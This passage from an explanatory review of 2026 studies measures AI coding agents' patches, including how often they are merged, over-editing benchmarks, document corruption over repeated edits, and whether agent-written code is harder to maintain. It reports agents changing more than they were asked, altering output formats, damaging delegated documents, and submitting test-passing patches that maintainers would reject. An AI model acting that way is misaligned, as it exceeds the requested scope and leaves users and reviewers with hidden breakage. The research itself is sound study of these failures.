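The researchers counted tests as a separate purpose, so a bug fix with a test for that bug counted as two purposes, even though most reviewers would want them together. Combinations of tests with a new feature, a bug fix or a refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) account for up to 24 of the 40 percentage points. The agent still combined tasks more often than people did, but the difference in unrelated tasks is probably much smaller than the one in the table.

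*Refactoring Runaway* (2026) examined patches meant to resolve a reported problem and found that people mixed refactorings into their patches more often than agents did (37 percent compared with 21 percent). The extra refactorings made a patch less likely to compile and did not make it significantly more likely to solve the problem.

*Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that agents' patches are twice as large as the human ones on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, although length alone doesn't show how much of a patch is unneeded. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites an analysis by Destefanis and colleagues in which larger pull requests were less likely to be merged and met more friction in review, whichever agent had written them. This doesn't prove that splitting a patch would help, because larger patches are usually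 for harder tasks.

Estimates of how many of these pull requests are merged vary widely. Watanabe and colleagues found that maintainers merged 84 percent, but *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found that they merged 61 percent of 11,048 pull requests, all from projects with at least 500 stars (GitHub's version of likes). One reason may be who submits them. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) analysed 40,214 pull requests and found that the submitter's characteristics mattered most to whether a project merged them, for people and agents alike. The developers in Watanabe and colleagues' study also contributed their own code to the same projects, so the maintainers may have known and trusted them.

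*Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) lists 12 reasons why agents' bug fixes were not merged. They include failing tests and incomplete fixes, but workflow and timing also played a part, so a rejection does not always mean that the code was wrong.

Reviewers' effort is harder to predict than their decisions. The models in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) predicted very accurately whether a newly opened pull request would be accepted. They were much less accurate for the number of comments and the time to merge, which seem to depend heavily on the project's practices and on who is available. This fits what Kudrjavets and colleagues found for people's pull requests.

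A change may need more work after it is merged. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,210 merged bug fixes which found that a merge is weak evidence of the code's quality afterwards. Researchers have to follow each merge over time to measure later rework. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) does this by looking for verified fixes within 30 days. It compares merges from the same project that have similar numbers of files, so that a generally buggy project does not distort the result.

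Splitting an agent's patch can make such later corrections easier. Programmers save their work in steps called commits, and *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* describes having an agent divide a tangled patch into an ordered series of single-purpose commits. Suppose one of eight commits introduced a bug. A programmer can test the version after the fourth commit to learn which half contains the bug, then keep halving that group in the same way. Three tests will find the faulty commit, and she can often undo it without losing the other seven. This method works only if the program runs at the intermediate steps.

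It is still uncertain whether such tools save people time in practice. Researchers commonly test them by combining several real commits and checking whether the tool can separate them again. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* points out that this test doesn't show that the resulting commits are useful to anyone.

### Patches that pass the tests but not the review

SWE-bench Verified scores an agent's patch by running tests, but a project's maintainers also have to keep working with the code. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the benchmark's projects, reviewed 296 patches by AI agents. About nine in ten of these patches had passed the tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch or request changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

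Reviewers can be inconsistent, so the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged. They accepted only 68 percent of these. Dividing a model's acceptance rate by this baseline gives its adjusted score, so a rate of 34 percent would become 50 percent. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged about half of the agents' patches that had passed the tests.

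Their reasons fell into three main groups. Some patches were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others solved the problem but broke other code. Others did not actually solve the problem, or had bugs that the tests missed. The mix changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers more often found that its passing patches did not work properly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was considerably weaker than that of Anthropic's models.

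A rejected patch could still be easy to correct if it needed only a new variable name. The maintainers therefore also estimated how close each patch was to being ready to merge. The researchers then counted every patch that had passed the tests and was more than 80 percent of the way there as a success. This hardly narrowed the gap between the test results and the maintainers' judgments, so the rejected patches often needed more than a small fix.

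Small size was not enough to get a patch accepted. The human solutions to these problems changed only about 17 lines on average, so the tasks did not require large patches, but the agents' patches still often failed review.

The comparison was harder for the agents than real work because they could not revise their patches in response to comments, although the maintainers were lenient in ignoring missing tests. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old, and current models may do better. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) warns that the benchmark is increasingly contaminated, meaning models may have seen its problems or solutions during training. High test scores on it are therefore even weaker evidence that maintainers would accept a model's work on a new problem.

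### Models that point to the faulty line

If dividing a patch does little to help people find faults, a second model might help by pointing the faults out. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to write critiques of summaries, and people who read the critiques found flaws they would otherwise have missed. In 2024, OpenAI applied the idea to code with CriticGPT, a model that quotes possibly faulty passages and comments on each. For code containing naturally occurring ChatGPT mistakes, human judges preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those by paid human reviewers 63 percent of the time.

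CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. People who worked with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. False reports matter because somebody has to check them. In the sales example, the manager took six minutes to find the wrong exchange rate. If a critic had flagged that step and four correct ones, and each took two minutes to check, she would have needed ten minutes. That would still be worthwhile if she might otherwise have missed the error, but not if she had to check a list like that for every report and usually found nothing.

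Watanabe and colleagues cite their earlier study of ChatGPT in code review, in which developers doubted or disagreed with 31 percent of its suggestions. Google let code authors and reviewers mark comments from its automatic code checkers, which predate language models, as "Not useful". Engineers fixed or switched off the checkers that received too many such marks, and Sadowski and colleagues found that this was critical for keeping developers' trust.

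Measuring how many real faults a critic misses is harder, because nobody has a complete list of them. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) compares AI reviews with human feedback on actual pull requests, which is more realistic than planting defects. But human reviewers overlook a lot, as the third defect in the arcade game showed. A benchmark that treats their comments as a complete list of faults would penalise a model for finding one they had missed.

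## Benchmarks: whether models leave the rest alone when told to change one part

A model that changes more than it was asked to gives the reviewer more to check. Benchmarks can test for this on thousands of tasks because software can compare the text before and after a revision.

### A known bug in a short function

To measure over-editing, researchers need to know how small the right change would have been, so Zhu and colleagues created the bugs themselves. They took 400 short, correct Python functions from BigCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks with tests, and put one small bug into 232 of them and two into the other 168. For example, they replaced "<" with "<=" or made a loop run once too often. They checked that each altered function failed its tests. The smallest repair is to undo the bugs, which in half of the tasks means changing a single token (a name, number, operator or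 punctuation mark).

The researchers asked models to fix each function and compared the size of the model's change with the size of the smallest repair:

excess edit distance = d(model's repair, broken function) − d(smallest repair, broken function)

Here d is the number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one version into the other, divided by the number of tokens in the longer version. If a function has 100 tokens and one is wrong, the smallest repair has a distance of 0.01. If a model replaces 20 tokens instead, the distance is 0.20 and the excess is 0.19.

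Among repairs that passed the tests, the average excess was 0.195 across 50 combinations of models and settings. One function had an off-by-one boundary error that could be fixed by changing a single line. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60 that checked the input, converted data types, handled missing values and resampled a curve. Its version and the one-line fix passed the same five tests. Some other models typically added only two lines.

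Zhu and colleagues then repeated the experiment with an added instruction to "keep as much of the original code as possible". The table shows the results for some of the newer models, all with reasoning switched on.

| Model | Correct repairs: plain request | Correct repairs: asked to preserve | Excess distance: plain request | Excess distance: asked to preserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 93% | 0.07 | 0.06 |
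| Grok 4.3 | 86% | 88% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86% | 88% | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 83% | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72% | 81% | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Average of all 50 settings | 81.5% | 83.7% | 0.195 | 0.131 |

The extra clause reduced over-editing in all 50 settings, and correctness rose by 2.3 percentage points on average. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the clause leads models to treat the existing code as evidence of what the author wanted. The benchmark's design may also contribute to the gain in correctness, because every function was one or two small changes away from a correct version, and a model that rewrites more has more chances to break something.

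Stricter wording worked even better on Qwen3-14B, a small model with downloadable weights. Asking for the smallest possible patch reduced its excess distance from 0.123 to 0.035, and a limit of three changed lines reduced it to 0.024. Neither instruction reduced correctness. A larger model or more reasoning did not reliably help. Developers can also train models to make smaller edits, but users can already add such an instruction to their requests.

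A small edit distance is useful only if it makes review easier, so three software developers compared 100 pairs of correct repairs without knowing which models had written them. When a majority preferred one repair, it was the one with the lower excess distance in 94.8 percent of judgments about which looked easier to review and 96.9 percent of judgments about which was more faithful to the original. Nobody timed the developers, so we don't know how much time a smaller edit saves.

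The measure counts some reasonable repairs as over-editing. In a check of 100 correct repairs with a high excess distance, 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were valid fixes that differed from the expected one, and four were unclear.

The researchers also had GPT-5.5 classify the 530 correct repairs with the highest excess. About 64 percent added checks or fallbacks, 63 percent solved the task again in a new way, and 35 percent changed the function's output or side effects. For example, one function was supposed to save measurements of processor use as separate lines in a file. GPT-5.5 fixed the bug but also changed the file's format, saving all the measurements as a single list. The tests still passed, but any program that read the file line by line would have stopped working.

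### Removing an agent's patch one block at a time

Bugs in real projects rarely have a single known smallest fix, and a patch may be long for good reasons. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, therefore tested whether each part of a patch was needed. They analysed 7,660 runs in which a coding agent had solved its task, using 18 different models. Of these runs, 6,728 came from SWE-bench Verified and 932 from DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five programming languages. Their method has four steps:

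1. Replay the agent's edits on the original files and note which step of the run wrote each line.
2. Divide the final patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines.
3. Restore the original lines in one block, keep the rest of the patch, and rerun the task's tests.
4. Count the block as needed if a test now fails, then put it back and go on to the next one.

In one example, a function that reads dates should return nothing when the text is empty, but it raises an error. An agent submits a patch with four blocks: the fix, a check on the type of input, a renamed variable and a debugging message. Only removing the fix makes the test fail, so only 25 percent of the patch is needed.

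The researchers graded the developers' patches for the same tasks in the same way. On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 88.7 percent of the code blocks in an agent's patch were needed, compared with 86.4 percent in a developer's. On DeepSWE, the figures were 79.7 and 78.5 percent.

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model's patches still changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers' did, but most of the difference came from tests. Without test files, the ratio was 1.09, and for code alone it was 0.86. Goel and colleagues count every change to a test file as an extra edit, along with all unneeded blocks. Tests made up 61 percent of these extra edits, code 21 percent and documentation 13 percent. On DeepSWE, where the tasks were to build new features, code made up 58 percent of extra edits.

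A reviewer has to read the added tests, but they may be useful. The researchers planted 1,962 small bugs in code that agents had written. The agents' tests caught 68 percent of the bugs, while the existing tests in the same files caught 46 percent. Good tests make it easier to recheck the program (R) after every later correction.

On average, 11 percent of the code blocks in an agent's patch on SWE-bench Verified were unneeded. Across all patches combined, about 26 percent of blocks were unneeded. The per-patch average is lower because it gives a lot of weight to short patches, and many successful patches have only one block, which is needed by definition. Reviewers can't skip the unneeded blocks, because 89 percent of those examined changed how the program behaved, for instance by raising or hiding an error for unusual inputs.

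### A stricter check that favours the developers

A block can be useful even if no test fails without it. A third of the developers' own code blocks would count as unneeded if judged by the tests alone. Goel and colleagues therefore added a second check, in which GPT-6.1 Sol wrote short programs that called the changed code and printed the results. The researchers ran these programs on the agent's full patch, on the patch without the block, and on the developer's version. If the developer's version behaved like the full patch, they counted the block as needed.

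This check covered 3,559 agent-written blocks that had seemed unneeded, and 1,263 of them turned out to be needed. Another 1,586 changed the program's behaviour in a way the developer's fix did not, and 408 made no difference. The remaining 302 gave mixed results or matched neither version.

The comparison with developers depends on which check one uses:

| A block counts as needed if removing it... | Agents | Developers |
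|---|---|---|
| makes a test fail | 88.7% | 86.4% |
| makes a test fail, or removes behaviour that the developer's version has | 92.5% | 97.0% |
| makes a test fail, or changes any behaviour | 97.8% | 97.0% |

Agents are ahead by 2.3 points under the first check and behind by 4.5 under the second. But the second check is stricter on agents. It compares a developer's block with the developer's own patch, so the block counts as needed if it has any effect, while an agent's block counts only if it has the same effect as the developer's code. An agent that sensibly handled an unusual input would lose points if the developer had ignored that input. The third check treats both sides equally, but it is too lenient, because it counts over-editing as needed whenever it changes behaviour.

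We can't tell from these data whether agents or developers write more unneeded code. We learn more about the agents from the second check, which found that 45 percent of the blocks that no test required gave the program behaviour that the developer's fix did not have. A reviewer would have to decide whether she wanted that behaviour.

### When the unneeded code gets in, and how to remove it

Agents wrote 83 percent of the 3,987 unneeded code blocks as part of the fix itself. They wrote only 154 while exploring or debugging, like the message in the date example. Stopping an agent as soon as its own tests passed made almost no difference, because most of the unneeded code was already there.

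Goel and colleagues also tried two ways of cleaning up finished patches on SWE-bench Verified. In the first, a model had to justify every block of a patch and drop the ones it could not justify. In the second, software removed each block in turn and left it out if the agent's tests and the project's existing tests still passed. They could use the second method on only 2,495 patches, mostly because the other runs contained no test command that the software could reuse.

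| | Model justifies each block | Software removes blocks and runs tests |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unneeded code blocks removed | 36% | 67% |
| Share of removed blocks that were unneeded | 66% | 46% |
| Cleaned patches that still solved the task | 98% | 89% |

Removing blocks automatically breaks about one patch in nine, which is a lot of breakage for the sake of a shorter patch. The broken patches usually lost code for a case that neither set of tests covered. It would be safer to use either method to mark suspicious blocks and let the reviewer decide whether to remove them, though she would then have to look at some needed blocks too, as with CriticGPT's false alarms.

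Models that solve a similar number of tasks can differ greatly in how much unneeded code they leave. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash both solved about 81 percent of SWE-bench Verified, but Sonnet left an average of 0.34 unneeded code blocks per task, compared with 1.23 for Gemini. On DeepSWE, the models that solved more tasks also tended to leave more unneeded code.

### Why agents look more restrained in larger projects

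Much of the apparent disagreement between the two studies comes from what the researchers measured. Zhu and colleagues found that models fixing short functions changed far more than necessary, but they compared each repair with the smallest possible one, and few developers would score perfectly on that either. Goel and colleagues compared agents working on whole projects with developers, who also write code that no test requires, and found that the agents' code was about as necessary as the developers'.

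Removing whole blocks can also miss over-editing. Suppose a model fixes one line and surrounds it with 20 lines of unnecessary checks. All 21 lines form a single block, so removing it also removes the fix. The test then fails, and every line counts as needed. Excess edit distance would count the 20 extra lines. Block removal probably doesn't miss much over-editing on SWE-bench Verified, where the agents changed slightly fewer lines of code than the developers did.

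How a model makes its changes may also matter. The models in Zhu and colleagues' study had to write out the whole function again, so they could change any line. Coding agents usually send a command that replaces a particular passage and leaves everything else as it was. The studies also tested different models. OpenAI's were among those that over-edited short functions the most, but GPT-5.6 Luna, a later model, had the highest share of needed code on SWE-bench Verified. Nobody has run the same models through both tests, so we don't know how much each difference affected the results.

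Telling models to keep patches small may also be less effective in large projects. Goel and colleagues cite a study by Luo and colleagues in which such instructions barely helped there. This is less worrying if most of the additional lines are tests.

### Twenty edits to the same document

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures the damage models do to documents such as ledgers and recipes, which don't come with tests as programs do. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, uses real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, music notation and crystallography. Each editing task is paired with a second task that reverses it, so experts don't have to check the results. For example, a model splits a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges the files back into one ledger in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result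 is the original ledger.

The researchers wrote a separate scoring program for each field so that harmless differences would not count as damage. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each make up 40 percent of the score, and the tips make up the other 20. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score, but changing it to 0.2 kilograms does not. Each model made ten such round trips with a document, or 20 edits, and started every edit in a new session. It also received documents on related topics that it did not need for the edits, as an assistant with access to an office's files might.

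| Model | Content intact after 2 edits | Content intact after 20 edits | Runs with at least one large failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 73.1% | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 14.7% | 96% |

The three best models damaged about 25 percent of the content on average, and the average across all 19 models was about half. More than 80 percent of the total damage came from large failures, defined as round trips in which the score fell by at least ten points. A typical document therefore came through most edits almost unharmed and lost a large part of its content in one or two of them.

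This pattern makes the work hard to supervise. Suppose the manager asks for 20 revisions of her sales report over several weeks. Rereading all twenty pages each time would take her ten hours in total, but if she rereads the report after only a few of the revisions, she may well miss the one that damaged it. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best models mostly left it in place but made it wrong, and a wrong figure is harder to notice than a missing section.

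Models did much better with some kinds of document than with others. Laban and colleagues considered a model ready for a field if at least 98 percent of the content was intact after 20 edits. Seventeen of the 19 models reached this level for Python code, the only field where most of them did. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, reached it in 11 of the 52 fields. Models also preserved less of longer documents. GPT 5.4 kept 91 percent of the content in documents of about 1,000 tokens (word fragments), but 60 percent in documents of about 10,000.

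Giving models tools for reading and writing files and running code did not help. GPT 5.4 kept 68.3 percent of the content with these tools and 71.5 percent without them. This seems to count against the idea that agents leave more of a file alone because they edit it with commands, but the models in this experiment often wrote out the new files themselves instead, and the researchers describe their set-up as basic.

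Most of these tasks reorganise a whole document, so the 25 percent figure does not measure the damage from one small correction. The researchers found that splitting, merging and classifying content were significantly harder for a model than local changes. The average damage also works out at only about 1.4 percent of the remaining content per edit. The benchmark is more relevant to people who hand over a document for repeated, extensive changes.

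The results are also likely to be out of date, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since GPT 5.4 appeared in March 2026. The share of content left intact rose from 15 percent for the version of GPT 4o in the table to 72 percent for GPT 5.4, released 16 months later. Newer models probably do less damage, though rare large failures could remain a problem even if the average becomes very good.

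### Revising part of a plan or all of it

Software could prevent models from damaging text they should leave alone by not showing them that text. AMBIPOM, the prototype whose users edited plans as graphs, has a targeted revision feature that shows the model only the selected steps and their interface. Besides their user study, He, Kim and colleagues tested how well GPT-4o could revise plans this way.

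The researchers built the benchmark by damaging 200 correct plans in ways that a single instruction could reverse. To test whether the model could add a step, they removed one and described what was missing. To test whether it could merge two steps, they split one step in two. This produced 1,150 broken plans, each with a known correct version.

Targeted revision left all the other steps unchanged because the model had no access to them. But global regeneration also left 97 to 100 percent of the other steps unchanged, depending on the type of edit, so there was very little over-editing for targeted revision to prevent.

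The researchers also carried out the revised versions of the 250 broken plans for solving mathematics problems and checked the answers. The table shows how often the answers were right. In the third column, the model could see the whole plan but rewrote only the selected steps.

| Type of edit | Global regeneration | Targeted revision | Targeted revision with the whole plan visible |
|---|---|---|---|
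| Reword a step | 86.0% | 90.0% | 88.0% |
| Give a step to another agent | 86.0% | 80.0% | 72.0% |
| Merge two consecutive steps | 86.0% | 85.7% | 90.0% |
| Merge two parallel steps | 76.0% | 2.0% | 40.0% |
| Add a step | 86.0% | 12.8% | 37.8% |
| All edits | 84.0% | 54.5% | 65.7% |

Targeted revision was about as good as global regeneration at rewording a step or merging two consecutive steps. It nearly always failed at merging parallel steps and usually failed at adding a step, probably because these edits change what the selected steps pass on to the rest of the plan.

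Suppose the manager's plan had no conversion step. She selects step 2, which removes duplicates from the sales records, and asks the model to add a conversion to dollars after it. The model writes a good conversion step that outputs "sales in dollars". But step 4, which adds up the revenue, still takes in "sales without duplicates", and the model can't change that because step 4 is outside her selection. The new step fits into the plan, but nothing uses the converted figures, and step 4 still adds up euros.

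The software checked whether each replacement fitted, and it rejected 13 percent of those with an added step. It accepted more than 99 percent of the merges of parallel steps, but almost none of the resulting mathematics plans gave the right answer. Matching names at the boundary are therefore poor evidence that a plan works. The percentages in the table leave out the rejected plans, so they slightly overstate how well targeted revision did.

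When the model was allowed to change the interface, the share of correct answers fell from 54.5 to 18.7 percent, or to 50.6 percent if the model could see the whole plan. Changing one side of an interface breaks the steps that rely on the other side. To get a good result from targeted revision, the manager would have to select step 4 as well as step 2. She can do that only if she already knows which steps the change will affect, and working that out is much of the work of making the change (P).

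He, Kim and colleagues also had the model write a list of small operations, such as adding a step or removing a link, which the software then applied to the plan one by one. The list shows users exactly what has changed. This method worked well for rewording a step (90.7 percent correct) but poorly for adding one (26.8 percent). About a fifth of the lists contained an operation that the software could not carry out, and an early mistake could make all the later operations go wrong.

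Global regeneration changed so few of the other steps that it may be simpler to regenerate the whole plan and have the software highlight the differences, so that the user reads only the steps that changed. This is easy when a plan consists of separate steps with fixed labels. It would be much less useful for a ledger that a model has split into several files, because every line has moved.

Each broken plan in this benchmark had one artificial fault, and the instruction described exactly how to repair it, but real faults are messier. The researchers also had GPT-5.4 simulate a user asking for repairs to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 51 faulty plans. Global regeneration led to the right answer for 20 of these plans, and targeted revision for only one. Many plans had several connected faults, and for targeted revision the simulated user also had to work out which steps to select. Models newer than GPT-4o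 might succeed more often with either method, but they still couldn't repair a step they weren't allowed to change.

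## Benchmarks: whether code written by models is easy to change later

A program that gets the exchange rate from a single function can pass the same tests as one that repeats 1.08 in forty places. The difference appears only when somebody has to change the program, for example to make it look up the current rate each month.

To measure this difference, researchers have to change the program. The benchmarks in the previous section counted unneeded edits within one patch. Three benchmarks from 2026 give an agent a further task that builds on code a model has already written.

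### Agents that extend their own programs

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 programming problems, each split into three to eight steps, with 196 steps in total. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files for exact text or simple patterns. Step 2 adds JavaScript and C++, and step 5 adds three more languages, so an agent that scatters Python-specific code through its first version will have to rewrite much of it. The agent can't see the tests or the later steps. It starts each step in a new session with only the code it has written so far, and it can organise the program however it likes.

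None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. GPT 5.5 did best, passing every test, including those from earlier steps, on 14.8 percent of the steps. Without the earlier tests, its score would have been 28.1 percent. So in almost half of the steps where GPT 5.5 did the new work correctly, its code failed at least one test from an earlier step.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured two kinds of decay. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other lines or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complex. Each function gets a mass:

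mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Complexity here is the number of independent paths through the function, which goes up with every decision, such as an "if". Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. For example, a function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines has a mass of 200. Four functions with a complexity of 5 and 25 lines each have a combined mass of 100. A program made of these five functions has an erosion of 200/300, or 67 percent.

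The agents' programs averaged 68 percent erosion and 44 percent verbosity, compared with 34 and 19 percent in 473 open-source Python projects. Erosion rose over time in 77 percent of the agents' runs and 53 percent of the projects. In one of Claude Opus 4.7's programs, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps, partly because the agent wrote a nearly identical pair of branches for each of seven command-line options. Agents may do little to reverse such growth. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) cites a study in which developers made varied structural improvements when they refactored, while agents mostly made superficial changes such as adding annotations.

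The comparison with human projects is rough. Each agent step adds a whole feature, while the project histories are samples of up to 30 commits of any size. People also still maintain these projects, so the sample probably excludes many of the worst ones.

It is also unclear whether erosion makes the next change harder. Its correlation was only −0.02 with the share of tests passed at the next step and 0.17 with the cost of that step. The number of lines of code predicted both better (−0.21 and 0.50). Unlike propagation cost, erosion doesn't measure the links between parts, so a programmer could bring it down to zero by splitting one long function into ten short ones that all depend on each other.

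### Asking for cleaner code

Orlanski and colleagues tried two prompts meant to improve code quality. One listed habits to avoid, such as writing oversized functions and needless checks. In the other, they told the agent to plan, write a simple solution, and then refactor it.

| Model | Steps solved: plain prompt | Steps solved: habits to avoid | Steps solved: plan first | Erosion: plain prompt | Erosion: habits to avoid | Erosion: plan first |
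|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 11.2% | 8.2% | 64% | 42% | 55% |
| GPT 5.4 | 10.7% | 9.2% | 9.7% | 51% | 28% | 39% |
| GPT 5.5 | 14.8% | 9.2% | 8.2% | 49% | 21% | 29% |

Both prompts made the code much cleaner from the start, but it generally kept getting worse at about the same rate. Only GPT 5.4, with the list of habits, ended with cleaner code than it began with. The prompts raised the cost per step by 12 percent on average, and the agents solved no more steps than without the prompts, usually fewer. If complex functions had been the main obstacle to later steps, the agents should have solved more steps with cleaner code. This is one reason to look at training methods that reward maintainable code directly.

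In SlopCodeBench, agents passed all the core tests on 65 percent of steps at the start and 36 percent at the end. But later steps may be harder, and the benchmark has no run in which an agent attempts the same step on someone else's code.

### The same task on two versions of the code

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, made that comparison with a method called CodeThread. It starts from an existing benchmark task, such as a bug report and the project's code at the time, and has four steps:

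1. Empty the functions that the task concerns, leaving only their names and inputs.
2. Have an agent write them again from a description of what they did.
3. Keep the agent's version only if it passes all the existing tests and still fails the tests for the bug report.
4. Have the same model attempt the bug report twice, once on the developers' code and once on the agent's.

The researchers found 1,377 suitable tasks in 78 projects and ten programming languages. Their main comparison uses only the tasks for which all four models' versions got through step 3 (406 tasks, according to the published figures). The table shows the change in resolve rate, in percentage points, when a model worked on agent-written code. The last row is calculated from the published percentages.

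| Benchmark (shared tasks) | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (99) | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (32) | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro (259) | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench (16) | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |
| All (406) | −6.2 | 0.0 | −9.6 | −6.2 |

The average loss was about 5.5 points, ranging from 4.1 for bug fixes to 8.2 for refactoring. The 13.1-point drop amounts to 34 tasks, but the 12.5-point drop amounts to only two, and Claude's 6.2-point gain to one. GPT-5 solved as many tasks on agent-written code as on the developers' code.

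Patel and colleagues found that when a model succeeded on only one version, it was the developers' version 64 percent of the time. One predictor was whether the agent had changed how a function checks its inputs or handles errors. For example, an agent might return an empty value for a missing entry where the developers' code raised an error. Such changes multiplied the odds that the model would succeed only on the developers' version by 1.83, enough to raise a 60 percent chance to 73 percent. Standard measures of the first patch's complexity and length did not predict which version the model would succeed on.

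This finding concerns the interface more than the inside of the module. The function still works on ordinary input, but surrounding code may rely on the error. But this explains only part of the loss. A language model reviewed 262 of the failures on agent-written code. It traced the failing test to a change of this kind in 21 percent of them and judged 74 percent to be unrelated to such a change.

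### Inheriting an earlier mistake

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) follows agents over longer histories. Its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, contains 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. An agent attempts the second and third changes twice, once on top of the developers' earlier patches and once on top of its own. Five coding systems, each with two models, produced 1,996 pairs of attempts.

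The agents' success rate on the new tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they worked on their own code. When all the tests from earlier changes also had to pass, it was 14.0 points lower, falling from 33.6 to 19.6 percent. At the first change, where both runs start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction, so chance is unlikely to explain the later gaps. The gap on new tasks grew from 4.0 points at the second change to 7.2 at the third.

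The researchers then separated the cases by whether the agent's inherited code passed the earlier tests.

| Agent's inherited code | Pairs | Change in new tasks solved | Change when earlier tests must also pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 points | −21.9 points |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 points | +2.3 points |
| Passes earlier tests, and next task not already solved | 619 | −1.1 points | +2.7 points |

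When the inherited code passed its tests, the agents did about as well on their own code as on the developers'. When it failed, they rarely repaired it, and only 1.9 percent of those cases ended with every test passing. In one project, an agent wrote a helper to read a patch from text, but the helper wrongly dropped the line endings when it split the text into lines. The next task called for similar behaviour elsewhere, and the agent copied its own mistake. It solved the same task when it started from the developers' code.

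Many of these inherited faults came from unfinished work. In 28 percent of the failing cases, the agent had produced no valid change for the previous task. The agents never saw the tests their code failed. Programmers usually keep the tests from earlier tasks in the project, where an agent can run them, so agents in ordinary use may repair more than 1.9 percent.

### Hard-to-change structure or faults left behind

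These two studies seem to disagree. Patel and colleagues kept only code that passed the existing tests and still found a loss of about 5.5 points, while Pan and colleagues found almost no loss for such code.

Chance may explain some of this. A rough calculation from the number of tasks that went each way puts the CodeThread loss between 3 and 7 points. For new tasks on passing code, the interval in SWE-Maintain runs from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 1.6. A true loss of 3.5 points would fit both ranges, but not Pan and colleagues' stricter measure, which also counts the earlier tests and rules out a loss of more than 0.5 points.

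The tasks also differed. In CodeThread, the second task concerns the functions that the agent has just rewritten, and the developers' solutions change about three files on average. The typical SWE-Maintain task changes one file and 17 lines, and 55 of the 200 later tasks are unrelated to the earlier ones, so awkward structure has less opportunity to cause trouble. The cases with passing code were also easier. Starting from the developers' code, agents solved 54 percent of them and 24 percent of the others.

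However, Pan and colleagues also found that when an agent's earlier change had touched functions that the next task needed, the agent was more likely to succeed where it had failed on the developers' code. This result is based on only 53 successes, and the researchers call it exploratory.

The choice of models may matter as much as the choice of tasks. GPT-5 showed no overall loss in CodeThread, while SWE-Maintain used a later GPT model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Nobody has run the same models through both benchmarks. CodeThread's filter may also bias the results against the agents, because it discards any rewritten function that already fixes the bug. Both studies may favour the developers' code because it is public, and models may have seen it and the solution together during training.

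SWE-Maintain supports the view that agents mainly leave faults behind, and CodeThread supports the view that their code can be harder to build on even when it passes its tests. Neither gives much support to the common worry about long, complicated functions, because length and complexity did not predict failure in either study. Much of the remaining difference between the two findings depends on how thorough the tests are. If a test had checked which error the function raises, CodeThread would have rejected the agent's version as faulty.

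An example from SWE-Maintain shows that structure can still matter. An agent had to make a scheduling library work with a newer version of Python. The developers had defined the affected names once, at the top of the file, while the agent corrected each place that the task required. Both versions passed the tests for this task and the next. Later code in the project relied on the names at the top, so with the agent's version, eight of ten tests failed in a part of the program unrelated to the new task.

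The practice with the strongest evidence for project maintainers is running all the earlier tests after every change an agent makes. Tests of how functions handle bad input would catch some of the remaining problems.

### When a person makes the next change

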